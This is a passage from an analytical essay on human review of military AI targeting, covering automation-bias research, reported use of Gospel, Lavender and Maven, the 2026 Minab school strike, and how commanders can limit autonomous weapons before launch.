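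Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of research on automated aids by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Even when people do look, they miss more targets if targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory test of visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

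The aircraft experiments could not show this effect because the cadets had no chance to get used to reliable advice over weeks. Half the advice was wrong, and the typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes.

A more accurate recogniser is still worth having, even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. If 51 flags in every 100 are wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of those, about 15 wrong flags get through. If only two are wrong and the reviewer catches 10%, fewer than two get through. But if the force then moves the recogniser to unfamiliar terrain, where 51 flags in 100 are wrong again, and the reviewer still catches only 10%, about 46 get through. The reviewer may also be slow to realise that anything has changed.

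In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) describes how developers can weaken operators' checks on a weapon's identifications while trying to improve them. Developers test the weapon with its operators and change the screen or the training when operators reject correct identifications. In her example, testers distrust a correct label whenever the target is beside something that only looks like a school bus. Once the developers remove the misleading detail, the testers accept the label and the weapon scores better. But the same change could later hide a real school bus from an operator, and test scores would not reveal this unless the tests included real buses.

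### Remedies that people have tested

Skitka tried several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Errors did not decrease when a second person helped watch the instruments, when the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction, or when students were told that they must verify each one.

Students who were taught about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated aids, followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training. But they were no better at noticing events the aid did not announce.

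Making people answerable for mistakes has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots used to computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make people careful, or careful people may feel more responsible. Either way, telling operators they are responsible for an attack may not make them check the machine's identification more carefully.

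Telling people how reliable the machine is can help if they use the information. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The young civilians responded almost equally to both. Cummings and Mitchell found that without a visual display of uncertainty, their operators tended to treat all probabilities alike. A displayed confidence score would still mislead an operator when the recogniser gives a wrong identification a high score, as with the combine harvester.

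Another remedy is to ask for the person's judgment before showing the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice about meals. These methods reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did, but people liked them less. Both aircraft experiments also required an answer first, which may partly explain why the cadets switched to wrong advice much less often than Skitka's students obeyed false instructions. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much answering first helped.

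For a weapon, this method means hiding the software's label until the operator has examined the vehicle. That takes time, and the operator still knows that the software flagged something. Including some vehicles that the software did not flag would remove that clue but add work.

Planted test cases could counter people's tendency to miss errors that are rare. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice, in which the items people were looking for appeared often and feedback was immediate, helped them keep finding those items when they became rare again. A force could add known misidentifications to an operator's queue, as airports add images of weapons to baggage screeners' X-ray pictures, provided that approving one could never launch a weapon.

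Planted cases would also measure how well the reviewer catches false flags. If an operator rejects 14 of 20 planted flags, the best estimate is that they catch 70% of false flags, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. With 200 planted flags, the margin falls to about six points. The planted flags would have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, because an operator who easily rejects an obvious bus may still approve a farmer's old army truck.

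Experience alone does not reliably prevent automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that system interfaces contribute to this bias even in highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends keeping designs consistent so that operators who move to an upgraded system do not misread what it is doing.

### When the machine does better alone

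All these remedies assume that the person has something to add. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The average loss was 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. The losses came mainly in tasks that required choosing between options, as a target reviewer does.

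Whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The people knew enough about birds to tell when to trust the AI, but with the hotel reviews they often overruled it when it was right.

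None of these findings come from weapons, and averages across such varied tasks may not apply to them. The meta-analysis is still evidence against the common assumption that adding a person always makes a decision safer.

Davidovic argues that if a weapon system works better without a person in the loop, safety cannot be the reason to keep one there. She also sees no moral difference between choosing one target and describing a set of targets for a machine to find, if the information is equally good.

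A human veto cannot make a machine attack more civilians unless commanders loosen the machine's settings because of it, but it does harm when it blocks correct attacks. Suppose a person vetoes a fraction a of the machine's T correct flags and a fraction b of its F false ones. If H is the harm from one wrongful attack and M is the harm from sparing one real target, the check is worthwhile when bFH is greater than aTM. For the 386 vehicles, the check would block 137 wrongful attacks and 19 correct ones, so it is worthwhile unless sparing a military vehicle is more than seven times as bad as attacking a civilian one.

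When a base is under drone attack, the operator's veto can instead do more harm than good. Suppose the machine flags 198 hostile drones and two friendly ones, and the operator again rejects 10% of the correct flags and 70% of the false ones. The operator saves one or two friendly drones but lets about 20 hostile ones through. If each hostile drone could kill several people in the base, the veto leads to more deaths.

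People also make serious mistakes without a machine's advice. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and many Afghans, American forces followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours. They took the driver's stops and the containers he loaded into the car as signs of another bomb. They fired a missile from a drone at the car in a family courtyard, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers probably held water.

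Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law. He said video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though a viewer could easily miss the child. He recommended assigning someone to challenge the team's assumptions.

Several people were watching, and they had far more time than a Patriot crew. But they had already begun to suspect the driver, so more hours of video gave them more ordinary acts to misread. Software that recognises vehicles would not have corrected them, because it would have correctly labelled the car a white Toyota. Software that searched every frame for children might have raised an alarm in those two minutes. This suggests using software to check people's judgment, especially for details that a tense viewer is likely to overlook.

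The Kabul strike shows that people make mistakes, but it doesn't show that machines would make fewer. Davidovic's argument is sound if its condition holds, but nobody has publicly shown that it does for identifying people or vehicles in a city. Shaya's network did far worse on unfamiliar scenes, so a machine could be more accurate than a human reviewer in a test but less accurate than the same reviewer a month later in another place.

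To find out how well people check a particular weapon's identifications, evaluators would need to give the same real sensor recordings to the machine alone, to trained operators alone and to the two together. The operators would have to work full shifts, with wrong flags as rare as they are in the field, and the recordings would have to include places new to the software. None of the experiments with students, cadets or members of the public came close to these conditions. Records of past attacks are a poor substitute for such a test. The experimenters always knew which aircraft were hostile, but investigators may never learn who was in a vehicle that was struck, or whether an operator was right to reject a flag on a vehicle that then drove away.

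## Human approval of targets recommended by AI

The people in those experiments judged one object at a time, but officers in a military headquarters may have to work through long lists of targets that a decision-support system has proposed or ranked. This software can't fire weapons, and a person formally makes every decision.

### From raw data to an approval button

In a hypothetical case, software proposes bombing a car workshop because militants may be storing rockets there. Real systems differ in their details.

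| Step | What the approver sees | What is missing from the screen | What it takes to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the data | A map with the workshop marked on it | Reports in systems that do not feed this one | Searching those systems |
| Propose a candidate | The workshop, with a score of 0.91 | Similar workshops that scored just below the cut-off | Explaining why the score is wrong |
| Summarise the evidence | "Three trucks linked to a rocket unit visited this week" | The 60 other vehicles that came for repairs | Watching a week of video |
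| Estimate the harm | "Expected civilian deaths: 2" | The range of possible outcomes, and anyone whose phone was off | Asking for a new count of residents |
| Approve the attack | Two buttons | Doubts that an analyst mentioned aloud but nobody typed in | Writing a justification, while approval takes one click |
| Assign a weapon | An aircraft that can attack in 12 minutes | Later times or smaller bombs that might kill fewer people | Giving up the aircraft and planning again |

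Some of this filtering is unavoidable, because nobody can watch all the video a modern military collects. But the three trucks look much less suspicious to someone who knows that 60 other vehicles came for repairs the same week.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that an officer who receives a finished target profile cannot properly judge whether the attack is lawful, because the software has already selected the facts. She accepts software that only displays information and leaves people to work out what is a target. This distinction is hard to draw, since a map that highlights three trucks suggests a target. Commanders also approved profiles written by human analysts long before AI, but they could ask the analyst why a truck mattered, and the analyst might admit to being unsure.

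Objecting can also be riskier for an officer's career than approving. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out that officers take the blame if they wrongly overrule the software, but can blame the software if they approve a bad target. Designers can reduce the difference in effort between approving and objecting by requiring a written reason for approvals too, or by automatically putting a target on hold when its newest image is more than a month old.

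### Who sets the pace

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between time pressure that comes from the situation and time pressure that commanders create. A ship's crew cannot slow down an incoming missile, and a government that detects a nuclear launch typically has less than 30 minutes before impact. Faster software may not help even when the pressure comes from the situation. If it detects the launch three minutes sooner but officers need five minutes to verify the detection, they have two fewer minutes to decide how to respond.

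The workshop, by contrast, will probably still be there tomorrow. If ten reviewers cannot keep up with 100 proposed targets a day, their commander may tell them to work faster, but the enemy has not forced the commander to do so.

Commanders sometimes have good reasons to hurry. Mobile rocket launchers drive away, a militant may spend only one night at an address, and a force can surprise its enemy only once at the start of a war. But these reasons apply to some targets more than others. A force can attack the launchers first and spend another day checking buildings.

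### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known accounts of hurried approval come from Gaza. According to the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, Israeli forces used a system called Gospel to propose buildings to bomb after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. A second system, Lavender, marked people as suspected militants, and a third, Where's Daddy, alerted the army when those people arrived home.

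Gospel reportedly helped raise the number of new targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, about 730 times the old rate. Amoroso and colleagues attribute this comparison to unnamed officers, but Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, also made it publicly. An unnamed source told the magazine that the work was "like a factory", that there was no time to examine a target in depth, and that commanders judged staff by how many targets they produced.

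The magazine's report on Lavender, published in April 2024, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks. One described the reviewers as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

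The sources also said the army knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. This figure reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names early in the war. It estimates how often the system mislabelled people, not how often bombs killed the wrong person.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful.

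Later evidence has undermined part of the denial. A few days after the statement, the Guardian reported on a video of a 2023 talk in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find Hamas operatives during fighting in 2021. He also said that people made the decisions. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war had let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. This is close to what the magazine's sources had said about permitted civilian deaths, but the report does not confirm the 20-second reviews.

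The military may have been describing its rules, while the officers described what they did. If so, the rules could have required independent checks even though reviewers spent 20 seconds on each name.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice violated the duty to take precautions in attack. They also argue that by accepting a 10% error rate, Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it had no right to attack. That follows if the officers' accounts are accurate and reviewers caught few of the errors, but outsiders have not been able to check the accounts against the army's records.

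### What an officer can check in 20 seconds

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours of one person's time. Twenty reviewers could finish the list in a little over ten hours. Nobody has shown that every name received such a review, but reviewing them all this way would have taken little labour. At 30 minutes each, the same list would take 18,500 hours. Twenty reviewers working eight hours a day would need about 116 days, while 200 reviewers would need about 12.

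If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that a target is male removes only the women among them. If 5% of the 3,700 were women, for example, the check would catch 185 and miss 3,515.

The magazine's sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that once belonged to one. Hearing a man's voice on the phone would not reveal these errors.

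In 20 seconds, an officer can read a name and age, see the date on a photograph or notice a clinic next door if the screen shows them, but cannot find out whether a phone has changed hands or who else is sleeping in the house. A 20-second review could be a reasonable final check if somebody had already investigated those questions. But according to the magazine's sources, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind Lavender's recommendations.

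Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. The officer who called the Lavender reviews a rubber stamp reported spending 20 seconds on each, so a five-second minimum would do little to ensure careful review of the people on such a list.

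### Maven in the Iran war

The American military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. Project Maven began in 2017 to find objects in drone video faster than human analysts could. The system now combines more than 150 data inputs and supports targeting and command, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. According to press reports, Anthropic's Claude model has also run within Maven during operations against Iran.

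On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but the figure doesn't measure review time, because planners had prepared target lists beforehand and different teams could work at once. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that planners added hundreds of locations to the lists in the weeks before the war, and that the intelligence on some targets was several years old.

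Much of what is publicly known about Maven's role comes from Bloomberg's interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* summarises their account. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing proposed target lists and checking whether each target fitted the operation's objectives. With Maven, staff did much of that work in minutes.

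### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The school's land had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military.

Estimates of the number of people killed vary:

- The prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in April, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. It comprised 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a clinic technician.
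- Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.
- Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.
- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.
- The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 dead in March.

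The prosecutor's toll is the most detailed, and it closely matches the Airwars count, so the true number is probably nearer 156 than 175.

American investigators soon concluded in a preliminary assessment that the United States was responsible. The military's main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the base by about 2017. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted buildings and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main database.

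The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But images from 2017 and 2018 already showed the walls and the football pitch. The officials' imagery may therefore have been older than reported, or too poor in quality to show these details.

The military also missed chances to catch the mistake just before the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that the military repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut those teams, and a letter from Crow and Warren, two Democratic lawmakers, cites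 an inspector general's May 2026 review of the loss of such staff.

If the screen showed only the old record and an old picture, another minute spent looking at it would probably not have saved the school. Someone needed to look for a new picture or search the system that held the analyst's note. The site was a building next to a fixed base, so the military could have postponed that attack without giving up the rest of the operation.

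A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report is not binding. The Pentagon had still not published its own report in mid-October, although officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. The House and Senate defence bills both contain language meant to force the Pentagon to release its report.

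### Whether AI contributed

Whether software selected the school as a target is a separate question from whether people checked the target less carefully because they trusted the software.

No public evidence shows that AI selected the school. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself. The United States had identified the site as military years earlier, and the main database had never been corrected.

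The evidence that people trusted the software too much is stronger, though still second-hand. Officials told Bloomberg that Pentagon investigators counted over-reliance on AI among the causes. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, reportedly expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

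CNN's account complicates this explanation. If a computer warned that the intelligence was old and people ignored the warning to save time, they could not have been reassured by the lack of one. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a different program from Maven, or if the officers who dismissed them were not the ones who later relied on Maven.

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. This suggests Maven previously lacked a check that some users thought it performed.

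One US senator said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in targeting in the Iran war, but that she needed to know this for a fact, according to *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency. The officials' accounts of Maven suggest that AI was involved, but even proof that the military used AI for targeting would not establish that it used AI to choose the school.

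### A hearing and a letter

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. The witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch and a research fellow in applied ethics (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

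Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate AI errors. Their letter cites press reports that a targeting platform had relied on outdated location data in Minab. It also mentions an intelligence report from Special Operations Command Pacific that may have contained a hallucination, a false statement generated by AI. Because of that report, the military had begun an operation to intercept a ship, then called it off.

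According to CNN's account of the letter, relayed in Russian in Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), the false report was that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The senators said the incident had nearly led to a conflict. They asked for unrestricted access to the records of both incidents and any undisclosed ones.

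The letter relies on press reports, so it is not independent evidence that AI caused either incident. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material released with the letter doesn't establish the failures. The two errors the letter describes need different checks. A reviewer could catch an outdated record by asking for a recent picture, but to catch an invented claim about a ship's cargo, they would need to read the original intelligence and see that nothing in it supports the claim.

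### Faster decisions or a formality

The Pentagon argues that AI gives commanders better information sooner and leaves the decisions to them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools help his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). He said this would let leaders make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react.

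Speed could even improve human judgment. Suppose 12 analysts each work eight hours a day and need four hours to prepare a target. Together they can prepare 24 targets a day. If software cuts preparation to 30 minutes, they could still prepare 24 targets and spend the other three and a half hours on each one looking for mistakes. The commander decides whether they do that or prepare 192 targets with no extra time for checking.

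Critics expect commanders to choose more targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that AI can process data on a scale people cannot match, but argues that automation bias and shorter decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Amoroso and colleagues add that the software's recommendation can anchor the reviewer's judgment. They also argue that people tend to treat the information in front of them as complete, which makes it easy to overlook a note in another database.

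Both sides could be right, since review may be careful at some headquarters and a formality at others. A person approves every target in either case, so outsiders cannot tell which it is by asking whether there is a human in the loop.

### Signs of real review

Records of how reviewers work could help to distinguish the two.

**Time per review** is the easiest to measure. Investigators should look at the whole range as well as the average, because an officer who spends an hour on one target and ten seconds on each of 99 others averages about 46 seconds. They also need to know what the officer did in that time, since a target can be open on a screen while the officer is doing something else.

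**The rejection rate** is useful only if investigators have some idea of how many proposed targets are wrong. Suppose an independent check finds that 100 of every 1,000 proposed targets are mistakes, but reviewers reject only 10. Even if all 10 rejections are correct, the reviewers miss at least 90 mistakes. The same 1% rejection rate might be reasonable for a system that is wrong 1% of the time. Investigators should also count how many rejected targets reappear on the list a few days later with no new evidence.

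**Access to raw evidence** means that reviewers can open the original pictures, recordings and reports, and can search outside the system that made the recommendation. Investigators can use logs to measure how often reviewers do so. For buildings, they could also record how old the newest image was at the time of approval, which in Minab would have been more informative than the length of the review.

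The power to delay an attack matters when a reviewer doubts a target but cannot prove it is wrong. Investigators could count how often reviewers asked for another picture, how often commanders waited for it, and how many attacks went ahead despite an unresolved warning. They should also find out whether reviewers who delayed attacks got worse assignments or evaluations. Few officers will try to delay an attack if the only way to do it is to persuade a general during the opening hours of a war.

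The public evidence on Gaza and Iran covers some of these signs but not others:

| Sign | Gospel and Lavender, according to unnamed sources | The Iran campaign, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | About 20 seconds for one Lavender reviewer | Unknown, though preparing target lists took minutes instead of hours |
| Rejection rate | Unknown | Unknown |
| Access to raw evidence | No requirement to examine it | An analyst's note on the school was in a separate system |
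| Power to delay | Commanders judged staff by the number of targets | The military ignored alerts to recheck old intelligence |

Judging by the signs for which there is evidence, the reported Lavender reviews look like a formality. The reports on Iran suggest the same about the review of the school, but one disastrous target cannot show how carefully officers reviewed the other 1,000 or so. Both militaries could publish their rejection rates without identifying any target.

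## Setting limits before the weapon is launched

When a target appears too briefly for an operator to judge it, or when nobody can reach the weapon by radio, a commander can still make many of the decisions before launch. According to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, the limits a commander sets on a mission can have more effect than a last-minute intervention.

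In *The End of the Loop*, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a person is in the loop, partly because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. Suppose a fighter pilot orders an uncrewed wingman to carry out a manoeuvre. The pilot is in the loop if the loop includes the order, but perhaps only on the loop if it covers just what the wingman does next. DiNapoli would instead ask how people control the system at each stage of its development and use.

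### What a commander can limit

Limits help mainly by keeping harmless things out of the weapon's reach, so that its software has fewer chances to mistake them for targets. Wood (2026) gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell a tank from a car, but can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. A commander could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when enemy tanks may be out but farmers are probably not driving.

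A limit on area works only if the weapon measures its position accurately. If an enemy sends false satellite-navigation signals that shift the weapon's estimated position by three kilometres, the permitted area shifts by the same distance. The commander therefore needs a margin around the area, or a weapon that can also navigate by comparing the ground with a map.

A limit on duration reduces the number of people and vehicles that can wander into the area. It also stops the weapon from acting on old information, since a valley that was empty when a reconnaissance aircraft flew over may be full of refugees by evening.

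A limit on target type specifies what the software should look for, such as a shape or a radar signal, and what it should leave alone. Wood suggests loading a list of markings so that the weapon never attacks anything bearing them, and requiring several sensors to agree before it attacks. The commander could switch off a sensor that would not work in a particular place, such as a vibration sensor on soft ground, where tanks may cause too little vibration to detect. But requiring more sensors to agree makes the weapon miss more real targets.

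Restricting the number of attacks limits the damage a fault can cause, but does not make the first attack more likely to be right. If a drone carries six bombs, the commander can require it to stop after dropping one until somebody has checked what it hit.

Abort conditions are the only limits that let the weapon respond to changes nobody expected at that time and place. A commander might set a drone to break off if it detects a red cross, if more than two people are within 50 metres of the target, or if the target stops transmitting. But somebody has to think of each condition beforehand, and the sensors have to be able to detect it.

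### An empty valley and a busy town

Suppose a loitering munition searches for vehicles that carry radars. It has one warhead and attacks the first vehicle its camera identifies as a target. Like the recogniser in the earlier examples, it misidentifies 2% of civilian vehicles as targets. It finds a real radar vehicle about once per hour of searching.

In an empty valley, a civilian vehicle passes about once every ten hours, so the munition makes a false identification about once every 500 hours. Near a town, where 200 civilian vehicles pass every hour, it makes four false identifications an hour.

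If false identifications occur at an average rate of w per hour and correct ones at r per hour, independently of one another, the chance that the munition attacks a civilian vehicle within t hours is:

w / (w + r) × (1 − e^(−(w + r)t))

The fraction is the chance that the first identification is false, and the rest of the formula is the chance that the munition identifies anything before its time runs out.

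| Place and target description | Chance of attacking a civilian vehicle in 20 minutes | In six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Empty valley, appearance only | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| Near the town, appearance only | 65% | 80% |
| Near the town, appearance and a radar signal | 1% | 4% |

A commander who confines the munition to the valley for 20 minutes accepts a risk of less than one in 1,000 that it will hit a civilian vehicle. If the same munition searches near the town for six hours, it will probably hit one.

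The choice of place accounts for most of the difference. Cutting the time near the town from six hours to 20 minutes lowers the risk only from 80% to 65%, because the munition usually misidentifies a vehicle within the first 20 minutes. A better description of the target lowers the risk much more. The last row assumes that only one in 100 of the misidentified vehicles also gives off a signal like a military radar's.

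The time limit still matters in the valley, because the assumption that the valley is empty becomes less reliable over time. If police close the main road after two hours and send its traffic through the valley, the risk there will be the same as near the town. Such a change is much less likely within 20 minutes.

Tight limits also make the munition less likely to hit a radar. In 20 minutes it has about a 28% chance of doing so, whereas in six hours it would almost certainly hit something. A commander who needs the radar destroyed before aircraft arrive will want to relax the limits or launch several munitions. But ten munitions searching near the town for six hours by appearance alone would hit about eight civilian vehicles.

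The table also leaves out harm to people near a real target. In the valley, a blast would probably hurt nobody else. Near the town, a radar vehicle may stop beside a school, and the munition could identify it correctly and still kill children. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise this objection in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* to a newer version of the Harpy, which can search for up to nine hours, during which an enemy could move its radars close to schools or hospitals.

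### Does the machine have to respond to reasons?

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a commander who sets such limits is in control of the attack. In a 2018 paper, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for control. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. These reasons include facts, such as whether an object is a tank, as well as values, so the condition covers both resolving ambiguity and moral evaluation. Under "tracing", the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person's adequate understanding of the system and the moral stakes.

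Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because they could not follow the reasoning international law requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them.

Wood thinks tracking demands too much. He imagines setting his office thermostat in the morning and forgetting that a colleague is coming who has a medical condition and may fall ill if the room is cold. The thermostat can't respond to the colleague's condition, but Wood controls it and is to blame for the cold room. He argues that a weapon doesn't have to respond to reasons either, as long as the person who launches it understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and sets its limits accordingly.

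The thermostat example illustrates negligence well but is less helpful for surprises. Wood knew about the visit, so he could have chosen a different temperature. If the colleague had turned up unannounced, the room would still have been cold, but nobody would have been careless. Similarly, a bus may appear unexpectedly after a weapon is launched. The tracking condition is about whether anything can respond to the bus at that point, and a commander's competence before launch doesn't settle that.

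Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" if it carries out a decision that a person has already made. For example, a soldier who wants every armoured vehicle in one map square destroyed might launch a weapon that can do that. A "will-offloading" system leads people to defer to its judgment instead of using their own. Wood's main example is decision-support software, which can have this effect even when a person approves every target, because that person may simply accept the machine's recommendations. The officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each Lavender target would fit that description.

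Wood's argument usefully corrects the idea that a weapon is under better control whenever a person gives final approval for a strike. But Wood compares a careful commander with a careless reviewer. A commander could also be careless, for example by accepting the area and time limits that planning software recommends without asking who lives there. Wood admits that some decision-support software improves people's judgment, so the distinction depends more on how people use a system than on what kind of system it is.

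A person can also have control in Wood's sense and still make a terrible decision. He writes that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun, though in a negligent and criminal way. A commander who sent the munition to the town for six hours could therefore be in control of it. Wood's theory helps identify who is responsible for that attack, but other rules, such as distinction and the duty to take precautions, have to forbid it.

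### Control that depends on the weapon and the place

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard for all weapons. They want people to keep three roles: preventing harm when the weapon fails, bearing responsibility for what it does, and making sure that decisions about people's lives come from a moral agent. How closely a person must be involved depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

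1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks while a person can veto.
5. Software selects and attacks within limits that a person set beforehand.

By default, a weapon would have to meet one of the two strictest levels. Governments could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules. For instance, if a weapon only defends against objects and works in a predictable setting, a human veto would be enough. If a weapon attacks people or crewed vehicles far out at sea or in a desert without civilians, it could select its own targets, but a person would have to approve each one. This is partly to check whether anyone has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

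They generally find the fifth level unacceptable because they think "boxed autonomy" is not enough by itself. They make an exception when the area and time are so narrow that the choice of target can reliably be traced to a person. If a pilot fires a salvo of missiles at one particular line of tanks, the pilot has chosen the targets, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. If the pilot only marks out a box where tanks may be and the missile searches it, they think a link is missing between the pilot's decision and the attack. NATO's attack on the armoured vehicles near Sebha seems closer to the salvo example, since people had already found the group.

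Wood would probably count the search of the box as controlled too. The two theories may differ less in practice than they seem to. Both could allow the 20-minute search of the valley, and neither would justify the six-hour search near the town. They differ most over cases in between, such as an hour-long search over farmland with one road, where Amoroso and Tamburrini would put the burden of proof on the government that wants an exception.

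Their default deals with uncertainty cautiously, but it depends on governments agreeing to the exceptions. The slow talks in Geneva suggest that governments could take a long time to agree to a reasonable one.

### Writing the decisions down

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes "advance control directives" for weapons that act too fast for people to follow, for too long for anyone to stay attentive, or out of contact. The idea comes from medicine, where patients have written advance care directives since the 1970s to refuse treatments they would not want if they could no longer speak for themselves.

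A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulations, they could slow down a missile attack enough to discuss each decision, or speed up a months-long undersea patrol enough to stay attentive. The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's aims and attitude to risk. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from what the commander authorised, and list the records the weapon must keep for a later investigation.

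Devitt's medical comparison also implies that a commander can take full moral responsibility for signing only after seeing all the test results, just as a patient's consent means little if the doctor gave misleading information. A contractor who leaves out a weapon's 23% score on unfamiliar scenes should therefore bear some of the blame for what happens in such scenes.

She gives a strong argument against her own proposal. A great deal of evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot think through every combination of prognosis and treatment. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be limited to a few functions and won't develop new preferences. That makes the machine more likely to follow the plan, but the plan may still be wrong. A patient's doctors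 can also ask the family what the patient would have wanted, while a weapon out of contact can rely only on the document.

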